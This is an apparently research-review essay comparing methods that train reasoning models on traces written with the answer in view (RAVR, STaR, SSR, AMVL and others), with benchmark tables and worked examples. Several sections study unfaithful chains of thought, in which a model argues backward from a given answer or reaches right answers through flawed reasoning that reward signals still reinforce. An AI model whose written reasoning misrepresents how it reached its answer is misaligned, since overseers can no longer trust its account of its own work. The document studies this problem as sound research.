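| From the question alone | 2.3 | 0.3% | – |
| With the response in view | 31.5 | 5.8% | 38.0% |
| Told not to reveal the response | 34.7 | 5.6% | 36.7% |
| Told more forcefully, with a threat | 34.7 | 5.5% | 36.1% |
| From a skeleton, with the response in view | 22.8 | 4.6% | 54.8% |

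Peng and colleagues call a trace authentic reasoning if it falls below a cutoff on both measures. But they set each cutoff at the median of the four answer-visible methods' averages, so the last column ranks these methods against one another and doesn't measure how many traces are sound.

One possible remedy is to tell the model to hide the answer, as RAVR's prompt does. In these tests, that instruction slightly reduced the overlap in wording but raised trajectory anchoring by 10%. Peng and colleagues suggest that a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid revealing it, much as people told not to think of a white bear end up thinking of one. They list ways to test this by examining the model's internal activity, but leave the tests to future work.

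Hiding the answer clearly didn't remove its influence, but the evidence that hiding it strengthens that influence is weak. With Qwen3-8B, trajectory anchoring rose by only about 2%, and slightly more traces were low on both measures. An earlier measure had also seemed to show a harmful effect, but most of the effect disappeared when Peng and colleagues recalibrated the measure against traces written from the question alone, and they dropped it.

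### Planning the steps without the results

To address this, Peng and colleagues propose having the model plan the trace before writing it. In Structural Skeleton-guided Reasoning (SSR), the model sees the question and the response and lists 6 to 12 steps. Each step has one of eight labels, such as planning, inference or backtracking, and a short description that leaves out results. For example, the model might write "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5". It then uses this skeleton to write the full trace, with the response still in view.

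The paper proves a limit on how much the skeleton can reveal. Each label is one of eight, so it conveys at most 3 bits of information, and the labels of a ten-step skeleton convey at most 30 bits, plus whatever the descriptions leak. That is far less than a response of several hundred words contains. But an AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which takes only about 10 bits, so four labels could encode it completely. The limit therefore doesn't prevent the skeleton from revealing a short answer. It also covers only the skeleton, and the model can still copy from the response when it writes the trace.

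A plan can also reflect hindsight even if it states no results. For example, a plan for factoring 2,021 might say "Look for a nearby square." This includes no part of the answer, but a model that already knows the factors has a better reason to suggest it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of steps can depend on the answer.

In their tests, SSR reduced trajectory anchoring by 28% and probabilistic anchoring by 21% compared with ordinary answer-visible traces, but it did not reduce early disclosure. The first tenth of an SSR trace made the response more predictable by 0.035 bits per token, twice as much as the first tenth of an ordinary trace. SSR traces revealed less than ordinary ones only in about the last quarter.

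Peng and colleagues also ran an answer-swap test. They kept the question, replaced the response in the prompt with a different one, and had the model write the trace again. A larger change in the trace means it depends more on the response. Measured by shared word order, the change was 0.812 for ordinary answer-visible traces and 0.799 for SSR. Measured by shared content words, it was 0.903 for ordinary traces and 0.856 for SSR.

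These differences are small, and the absolute scores are hard to interpret because a model's wording also varies when it writes twice from the same response. The paper doesn't report how much. Different responses to a chat question may also call for different reasoning, so the test would be more informative on a question with one right answer. For example, a model could be told that the smallest prime factor of 2,021 is 47, when it is actually 43. If the model argued for 47 as confidently as it does for 43 when given the correct answer, its reasoning would clearly be following the answer it was given.

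Two language models also rated 500 traces for how much the response seemed to drive them, which is the measure most likely to detect backward arguments. GPT-5.4's ratings averaged 4.5 for ordinary answer-visible traces and 4.2 for SSR, while Claude Opus 4.6's averaged 3.6 and 3.4. Some ordinary traces were easy to recognize, including one with the comment that its thought process "aligns perfectly with the structure and content" of the response provided.

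### The effect on trained models

Peng and colleagues tested whether less anchoring makes better training data. They had a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, write traces for 100,000 chat questions, then fine-tuned smaller models on those traces. In a version called SSR-D, they first trained Qwen3-235B to write skeletons and traces in the right format. ArenaHard, in the table below, tests models on open-ended requests, and a language model grades the responses.

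| Traces used for training | Qwen3-8B, ArenaHard | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | Qwen3-32B, ArenaHard | Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (No training) | – | 70.0% | – | 73.3% |
| Response in view | 50.8 | 33.3% | 68.2 | 56.7% |
| Told not to reveal it | 51.5 | 35.0% | 68.8 | 52.5% |
| SSR | 56.3 | 40.0% | 70.1 | 56.7% |
| SSR-D | 59.5 | 44.2% | 72.0 | 59.2% |

SSR-D did best on both tests, but even its AIME scores were far below those of the untrained models. Peng and colleagues blame both the lack of competition maths in the training data and the direct, confident style of traces written with the answer in view. Separating these causes would require AIME scores for a model trained on unaided traces for the same questions, which the paper doesn't report.

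The paper does compare answer-visible traces with unaided ones on ArenaHard, using 16,000 questions. Training on traces that Qwen3-Max-Preview wrote unaided gave a score of 45.2, compared with 44.0 for ordinary answer-visible traces, 48.2 for SSR and 55.1 for SSR-D. Seeing the response therefore seems to have lowered the score by about one point. SSR-D scored eleven points higher than ordinary answer-visible traces, so most of its gain must come from something other than recovering that point.

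One possible source is the larger model's own training, which used reasoning written by Qwen3-Max. Planning ahead may be another. When the skeleton was mixed in with the reasoning instead of coming first, Qwen3-8B's ArenaHard score fell from 59.5 to 52.2, close to the 50.8 for ordinary answer-visible traces. (The published formula for training the smaller models with SSR-D also keeps the response in the prompt. If that isn't a mistake in the formula, these models practised under conditions that don't match how people would use them.)

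### The criticism of RAVR

RAVR trains a model to reason more like it does when it knows the answer, so shortcuts from that reasoning could spread to its unaided reasoning. Li, Gao and colleagues raised this objection in *Multimodal Continuous Reasoning via Asymmetric Mutual Variational Learning* (July 2026), describing methods like RAVR as highly susceptible to answer leakage. They argue that the posterior, which is the model when it sees the answer, builds its reasoning from the answer instead of the question, and that the KL term then makes the unaided model imitate reasoning that depends on information it won't have in use.

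Their own method, AMVL, answers questions about images. The model reasons with eight vectors of 512 numbers each instead of text, then uses them to write the answer. It draws the vectors from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The prior sets its centre and width from the question alone, while the posterior also uses the answer.

Li and colleagues split the posterior's centre into a part m(x) that depends on the question and a shift δ(x,y) that depends on the answer. Minimising KL(q ‖ prior) then moves the prior's centre to m(x) plus the average shift, an effect they call shift contamination. For example, if two answers are equally likely and shift a coordinate by 3 and by 1, the prior shifts by 2. But a useful posterior has to differ from the prior. If knowing the answer leads the posterior to a better method, the average shift includes that method, and the prior should learn it. The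 algebra doesn't distinguish this helpful hindsight from harmful shortcuts.

The remedy uses two KL terms, where q is the posterior. KL(q ‖ prior) changes only the prior and moves it towards the posterior. KL(prior ‖ q) changes only the posterior, and penalises it for giving low probability to reasoning that the unaided model would produce. In the Gaussian case, this second term pulls the posterior's centre back towards the prior's, more strongly when the posterior is narrow. Li and colleagues introduce the second term later in training and give it less weight, because the prior is poor at first.

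| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | V* | HRBench4K | HRBench8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No KL term | 81.15% | 70.50% | 67.38% |
| KL(q ‖ prior) | 82.72% | 72.12% | 67.75% |
| KL(prior ‖ q) | 82.20% | 71.75% | 67.25% |
| Both | 84.29% | 72.12% | 68.50% |
| Both, in the opposite order | 80.63% | 72.38% | 68.25% |

These three tests require the model to find fine detail in images. Adding the second term to the first raised scores by 1.6, 0 and 0.8 points. Changing the order of optimisation made a larger difference on V* (3.7 points). The version with only KL(q ‖ prior), which contamination should affect most, still did better than training without any KL term. So if there was a mismatch, it had little effect here.

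AMVL as a whole raised the average on these tests from 69.4% to 75.0%, compared with 74.1% for the next-best method. On seven tasks from the BLINK visual benchmark, it raised the average from 56.1% to 66.9%, compared with 62.7% for the next-best method. These comparisons didn't include RAVR, so they don't directly test the criticism of it.

RAVR is less one-sided than the criticism implies, because its KL term already changes the model under both prompts. Adding KL(prior ‖ q) could do harm on hard text problems. In the counting problem, the unaided model takes the usual wrong approach 79% of the time. Pulling the answer-prompted model towards the unaided model's distribution would replace some of its bare assertions, but also some of its sound traces, mainly with the usual mistake. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by training their posterior on unaided traces, weighted by how well they lead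 to the answer.

### RAVR's evidence that its traces are independent

Besides GPT-5's judgments in their pilot, Lin and colleagues' only other check for shortcuts was to search the model's output for the phrase "reference answer" throughout training. The phrase became rarer in traces written with the answer in the prompt and never appeared in those written without it.

Both checks mainly detect explicit references to the answer. The judge's instructions for assessing independence mention obvious traces of the answer and statements such as "I know the answer is X". The lucky division and the backward argument about 2,021 would probably pass. The phrase could also become rarer just because the model gets better at following its prompt.

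The example about energy sources illustrates the problem. In its private reasoning before the monologue, the model writes that the reference answer is geothermal and adds, "But I need to figure out why". It first estimates a capacity factor of 60–70% for geothermal power, then considers 80–90% and concludes that this is probably right. The monologue, which GPT-5 accepted, leaves out the remark about the answer and includes the claim that the capacity factor often exceeds 60–70%.

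A better test would be to tell the model instead that the answer is hydroelectric power and see whether its estimate for hydroelectric rises again to the 80–90% it gave unaided. Lin and colleagues didn't try this. Answer-prompted and unaided reasoning became more alike during training, which could mean that the answer-prompted traces relied less on the answer. But they would also become more alike if the unaided model had picked up the shortcuts, as Li and colleagues fear.

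### Does the model still reason the way it writes?

A trace can be sound but unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't accurately describe how the model reached its answer. For example, a model might recall 43 from memory and then write out a valid search through the primes. Training on answer-prompted traces could plausibly make this more common. The model that wrote those traces was given the answer first, so a model trained on them may learn to guess when it doesn't know the answer and then argue for its guess.

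None of these three papers directly tests whether a trained model's answers depend on its reasoning. Peng and colleagues measured only the traces they trained on and the resulting benchmark scores. Lin and colleagues counted words, and the vectors in AMVL aren't written reasoning. In one STaR example, the model's reasoning pointed to an airport, but it chose the hinted answer, "train station". A single case doesn't show how often this happens.

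Researchers could test this directly by fine-tuning two copies of a model on the same questions, one on traces written with the answer in view and the other on correct traces written without it. They could then interrupt each copy's reasoning at different points, or insert a mistake, and record how often the final answer changed. If the first copy's answers were usually settled after a sentence or two, or survived the mistakes more often, its written reasoning would be a less faithful account of how it reached them. The pairs of models that Lee and colleagues trained on the same 935 maths problems would suit this test. The test questions would need to be hard enough that the model depends on its reasoning, because either copy could answer easy ones correctly whatever the trace contained.

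## Which correct traces each method reinforces

Many traces can reach the same right answer, and every training method favors some over others. The rule a method uses to choose among them implies an assumption about what makes a trace worth learning. The table compares these rules, with GRPO for reference.

| Method | What the model sees when it writes the trace | Filter | Weight of the remaining traces | Can a never-solved question contribute? | Data needed |
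|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Question | None | Reward relative to the group | No | Answers |
| STaR | Question, plus the answer on a second try | Right final answer | Equal | Yes, if a hinted trace passes | Answers, a few worked examples |
| TRICE | Question (the starting trace may use the answer) | Right final answer | Exact posterior, once the memory has settled | Only through its starting trace | Answers |
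| GFlowNet | Question | None | Prior × utility | In principle, but it needs good seeds | Answers, seed traces |
| ExPO | Question and answer | None | Fixed coefficient, or preferred to an unaided attempt | Yes | Answers |
| VeriFree, RLPR | Question | None on traces | Probability of the answer | Weakly, by ranking failed attempts | Answers |
| RAVR | Question and answer | Must beat the unaided average | Gain in the answer's log-probability | Yes | Answers |
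| CoVRL | Question, plus the answer half the time | None | Log-probability of the answer, relative to the group | Yes | Answers |
| Variational posterior of Zhou and colleagues | Question and hint | Best of eight traces | Likelihood ratio per token × share of right answers | Yes | Worked solutions and long traces, in the main tests |
| Inverse model of Korman | Question and answer | Unaided model must answer correctly from the trace | Equal | Yes, if a trace passes | Answers, and some solved questions |
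| POPE | Question and the opening of a solution | None | Reward relative to the group | Yes | Worked solutions |
| ReGFT | Question and 80% of a solution | Right final answer | Equal | Yes, if a guided trace passes | Worked solutions |
| ARG | Question, then the opening of a solution if all attempts fail | Right final answer, or the solution itself | Reward relative to the group | Yes | Worked solutions |
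| OPSD | Question (only the teacher sees the solution) | None | Agreement with the teacher on each token | Yes, if the teacher can judge the attempt | Worked solutions |

A "yes" in the fifth column means only that such a question can change the model. The change may make the model worse, especially with ExPO's unfiltered explanations.

### Rescoring the four traces

The counting problem shows how much these rules differ. Suppose, as before, that when the prompt includes the answer, the model writes the bare assertion 50% of the time, the sound trace 30%, the lucky guess 15% and the usual mistake 5%. The table shows what the model would learn from under each rule.

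| Idealised rule | Sound trace | Usual mistake | Lucky guess | Bare assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR's hinted traces, or ExP-GRPO's explanations | 30% | 5% | 15% | 50% |
| TRICE, or exact importance weights | 24% | 21% | 53% | 3% |
| Importance weights averaged per token | 48% | 0% | 3% | 49% |
| RAVR's KL term, acting on the unaided model | 36% | 0% | 0% | 64% |
| Exact posterior with the forward-consistency filter | 90% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
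| Right answers reached from the opening of a sound solution | 95% | 1% | 4% | 0% |

STaR treats all traces that end in the right answer as equally good. If the right answer is 36 and the hinted model always ends on it, the filter keeps every trace, so the mix of traces stays the same.

ExPO's two criteria, likelihood and utility, rank the four traces in opposite orders, so no trace beats another on both. From most to least likely, the traces are the usual mistake, the guess, the sound trace and the assertion.

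When two traces are equally useful, exact importance weighting gives more weight to the one the model is already more likely to write, so it favors familiar lucky guesses.

Korman's forward-consistency filter requires higher utility. If the inverse model matched the exact posterior, and 36 weren't the likeliest guess, the filter would remove the mistakes and guesses, because the unaided model would usually give a wrong answer after them. Nine in ten of the remaining traces would be sound. If the same filter were applied to STaR's hinted traces, 38% of the remaining traces would be sound and 62% would be assertions. A method therefore needs both to favor traces that are likely under the unaided model, which removes assertions, and to require high utility, which removes guesses. Korman's real inverse model only approximates the posterior.

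RAVR rewards traces for increasing the answer's log-probability, and its improvement score is slightly higher for the assertion (4.10) than for the sound trace (3.99). The average score for the mixture above is 3.52, so guesses (1.79) become less likely under the answer prompt, while sound traces and assertions gain probability at about the same rate.

That leaves the KL term and the prompt to discourage the assertion. If each trace is treated as a single token, the KL term penalizes the assertion and the sound trace about equally. The update follows the slope of RAVR's divergence estimate, 1 − r, where r is the trace's unaided probability divided by its answer-prompted probability. This slope is 0.998 for the assertion and 0.967 for the sound trace, even though the estimate itself is 5.2 for the assertion and only 2.4 for the sound trace. The term also trains the unaided model to write both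 traces, and 64% of this effect goes to the assertion because it is more common. In this simplified case, the main protection is the prompt's instruction not to merely restate the answer. Real traces have many tokens, so the balance also depends on how the code averages over them.

Solution guidance favors traces that follow naturally from the reference solution. Suppose that, after the opening of a sound solution, the model continues soundly half the time, makes the usual mistake 30% of the time and guesses 20% of the time. Then 95% of its right answers come from sound traces. However, the guidance doesn't help equally sound approaches that start differently. ARG's stated ideal is the exact posterior, which favors guesses. In this example, the prefixes improve the reasoning because they keep ARG from matching that posterior.

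OPSD rewards agreement with a copy of the model that was given the solution. If that copy were given only the answer and produced the mixture above, its grades would be +6.2 for the assertion, +3.4 for the sound trace, −0.3 for the guess and −2.8 for the usual mistake. A student that matched it perfectly would write assertions half the time. A copy given a full solution would probably grade the sound trace higher.

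### How many right answers rest on flawed reasoning

The counting problem is invented, but researchers have measured how often real models reach right answers through bad reasoning. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took maths solutions with correct answers from three models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, and used Qwen3-32B to check them for flaws such as guessing or skipped reasoning. It flagged 20–40% of them. Flaws were most common on questions that a model rarely solved.

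Human readers find more. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) sorted questions by how many attempts it took to get at least one that passed an automatic checker and one that failed. Experts and two language models then re-examined a sample of the passing attempts.

| Share of passing attempts judged to be false positives | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
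| Human experts | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

For the hardest group, the experts rejected about half of the attempts that an answer-based method would have trained on. Rao and colleagues explain the trend with a simple model. If one attempt in N passes, and a wrong attempt passes with probability ε, the false-positive share is

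(N − 1) ε / (1 − ε)

This share rises with N, as the observed share does, but much too steeply. ε has to be about 0.22 to give 28% at N = 2, and the share would then exceed 100% at N = 5. Wrong attempts must therefore pass less often on harder questions. The measurements also stop at eight attempts, so they don't show how bad the successes are on questions that a model solves once in a thousand attempts.

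The gap between the experts and the models suggests that model judges miss many flaws. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) offers a possible reason. It trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of GPT-oss-20B as the model evaluated solutions. On a held-out test, the best probe distinguished valid from invalid reasoning about 89% of the time. But when invalid reasoning led to a right answer, the model's activity resembled its activity for valid reasoning. As the evaluation went on, the correctness of the answer tended to override the model's initial recognition that the reasoning was invalid.

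This bias could have inflated the results of RAVR's pilot study, whose judge saw the reference answer, and lowered the estimate in *FAPO*. However, Ding and colleagues found that several models were overcritical judges, flagging trivial matters such as unsimplified fractions.

Flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer can also pass step-by-step checks. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) examines a system that certifies an answer only if its steps pass verification. On GPQA, a separate GPT-family model reviewed 105 certified attempts without being given the answers. In 25 of them, the answer was right but the reviewer rejected the reasoning. A second reviewer, which judged only 57 of the attempts, brought the total to 31. Some rejections may be mistaken, because no human checked them and the reviewers saw versions of the attempts that left out some intermediate information.

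### Whether reinforcement learning reduces the flaws

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that rewarding right answers is enough to favor sound reasoning. They assume that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, and that the group of responses sampled for each problem is large and contains both right and wrong answers. Under these assumptions, they prove that GRPO gives sound reasoning a positive advantage on average and unsound reasoning a negative one.

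The counting problem satisfies the assumption about reasoning because the sound trace succeeds 90% of the time and the unsound traces together succeed 2.9% of the time. With a very large group, the average advantage is +4.5 for sound reasoning and −0.05 for unsound reasoning. The −0.05 is an average over the usual mistake at −0.15, the lucky guess at +0.33 and the bare assertion at +5.0, so GRPO reinforces two of the three unsound traces even though the theorem holds. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce bad reasoning when a model's biases happen to produce right answers.

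They trained Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO and had an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judge the reasoning in each trace several times. The share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the first few steps through the end of training. It rose even on questions the model had failed in all 64 attempts before training, though accuracy on those questions rose faster. On easier questions, a substantial fraction of right answers still had flawed reasoning even after the model was getting most questions right almost every time.

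They also tested another model trained this way, counting an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning were right. On AIME 2024 and 2025, it beat the untrained model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. With ordinary pass@k, the untrained model caught up, partly because it reached some right answers through flawed reasoning. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, training did not improve results.

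Ding and colleagues found no such decline in flaws when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy rose steadily, but the share of right answers with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%. This is surprising because they also found that flaws are rarer on questions a model solves often. The two studies used different models and judges, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

Rewarding only correct answers can lead a model to stop writing out its reasoning. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) describes this happening when Qwen2.5-7B was trained to find the longest increasing subsequence of a list of numbers. After a few updates, the model gave only terse answers. Adding a reward for the required format kept responses close to their original length.

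Ding and colleagues penalized flawed reasoning directly. They trained a 4-billion-parameter judge to detect it, and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer with sound reasoning, 0 for a correct answer with flawed reasoning, and −1 for a wrong answer. Flawed successes therefore score above average while wrong answers outnumber sound successes, and below average once sound successes outnumber wrong answers. This reduced the share of flawed successes and improved scores on AIME and GPQA-Diamond.

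On the hardest questions, however, the penalty may have no effect. Suppose seven of eight attempts are wrong and the eighth is a lucky guess. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the guess gets an advantage of +2.65 whether its reward is 0 or 1. The penalty matters only when the group also contains a sound success. Ding and colleagues intend flawed successes to help early in training, but if the model never reasons soundly on a question, training would keep reinforcing flawed successes on it.

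### Why published scores can't rank the methods

The papers used different models, training data and baselines. The original STaR paper used GPT-J, Korman used Qwen3-0.6B, and Zhou and colleagues started with traces from much stronger models.

Lin and colleagues criticise STaR and ExPO for judging traces only by whether they end in the right answer. But their main comparison includes neither method, so RAVR's lead doesn't show that its improvement score selects better traces than STaR's simple filter does.

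Even scores for the same untrained model can differ by more than most methods gain. Zhou and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B-Base scores 65.2% on MATH-500 before training, while *LatentRevise* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports 33.7%. Training on about 14,000 problems with the latter paper's method raised the model's score to 67.9%, 2.7 points above the untrained score that Zhou and colleagues report. Differences in prompts, length limits and how programs extract answers can produce such gaps.

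Qwen3-1.7B shows a similar discrepancy. In the RAVR tests, it started at 20.0% on AIME 2024 and 23.3% on AIME 2025, and RAVR's best scores were 29.2% and 23.8%. In the OPSD tests, before training, the same model averaged 37.1% across those two competitions and HMMT 2025. Someone comparing RAVR's best scores with that average would wrongly conclude that RAVR made the model worse.

### The closest head-to-head tests

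None of these teams tested STaR, ExPO and RAVR together on the same data, but several compared some of the underlying ideas. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) includes a baseline like STaR's second attempt. Before fine-tuning, the model writes a rationale for every expert answer, and it is then fine-tuned on the rationales and answers together. The paper's own method, RARO, trains a critic to tell expert answers from the model's, and rewards the model for answers that the critic misclassifies as expert answers. RARO beat the baselines that used no answer checker by 13.7 points on Countdown and 8.2 on DeepMath, and on Countdown it nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with a checker. Rationalization therefore did much worse than reinforcement learning on Countdown, though this version lacked STaR's filter and repeated rounds.

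Guo and colleagues tested their method, LatentRevise, on questions that the untrained model failed in all 32 attempts. There were 6,580 such questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and 3,642 for Qwen3-8B-Base. LatentRevise takes the first 80% of a failed attempt and adjusts its token vectors to make the right answer more likely and the original ending less likely. The model then writes a new ending, which the method keeps if the answer is right. Each adjusted vector must remain a weighted average of real token vectors, so that the method can't encode the answer in meaningless numbers. Like RAVR, LatentRevise favors traces that make the right answer likely, but it searches for them close to the model's own failed attempts.

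| Average on four maths tests | Qwen2.5-1.5B, pass@1 | Qwen2.5-1.5B, pass@32 | Qwen3-8B-Base, pass@1 | Qwen3-8B-Base, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.1% | 46.7% | 18.2% | 64.4% |
| GRPO, 8 attempts per question | 14.7% | 44.8% | 19.4% | 62.8% |
| GRPO, 16 attempts | 17.7% | 50.7% | 21.0% | 58.9% |
| OPSD, with only the answer shown to the teacher | 7.1% | 40.4% | 16.1% | 60.4% |
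| Fine-tuning on revised traces | 17.6% | 50.5% | 21.3% | 64.5% |
| GRPO with revised traces | 18.1% | 53.5% | 22.6% | 65.1% |

OPSD left both models worse than before training. Its teacher, a copy of the model, was given only the answer, so this is weak evidence about OPSD with full solutions. But it suggests that agreement with the teacher is a poor training signal when the teacher has so little extra information. GRPO with 16 attempts did almost as well at pass@1 as fine-tuning on the revised traces, so the models could probably solve some of these questions on their own. Adding revised traces to GRPO helped most clearly at pass@32, where it beat GRPO with 16 attempts by 2.8 and 6.2 points.

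Rao and colleagues compared different hints within a single method, PACE. The model makes two attempts at each question. If both fail, it writes a corrected trace, and DPO trains it to prefer the correction to the failed attempt. PACE keeps a correction only if the model reaches the right answer from its reasoning alone, much like Korman's filter.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Average on five maths tests |
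|---|---|
| None | 17.9% |
| DPO on two unaided attempts, with no corrections | 21.7% |
| PACE, with the answer and the failed attempt in view | 22.2% |
| PACE, with only the answer in view | 18.0% |
| PACE, without the filter on corrections | 21.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the corrections alone | 11.0% |

Corrections written from the answer alone removed nearly all the gain from ordinary DPO. Also showing the model its failed attempt avoided this loss, perhaps because the model then had to find a specific error rather than just justify the answer. However, the full method's half-point lead over DPO without corrections is within the variation between runs.

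The last row makes it harder to rank methods by the traces they choose. Corrections that worked well as the preferred responses in DPO pairs lowered accuracy by 6.9 points when the model simply imitated them. STaR imitates its traces, ExP-DPO compares them with failed attempts, and RAVR rewards them, so even a controlled comparison would have to separate the effect of the chosen traces from the effect of how the model learns from them.
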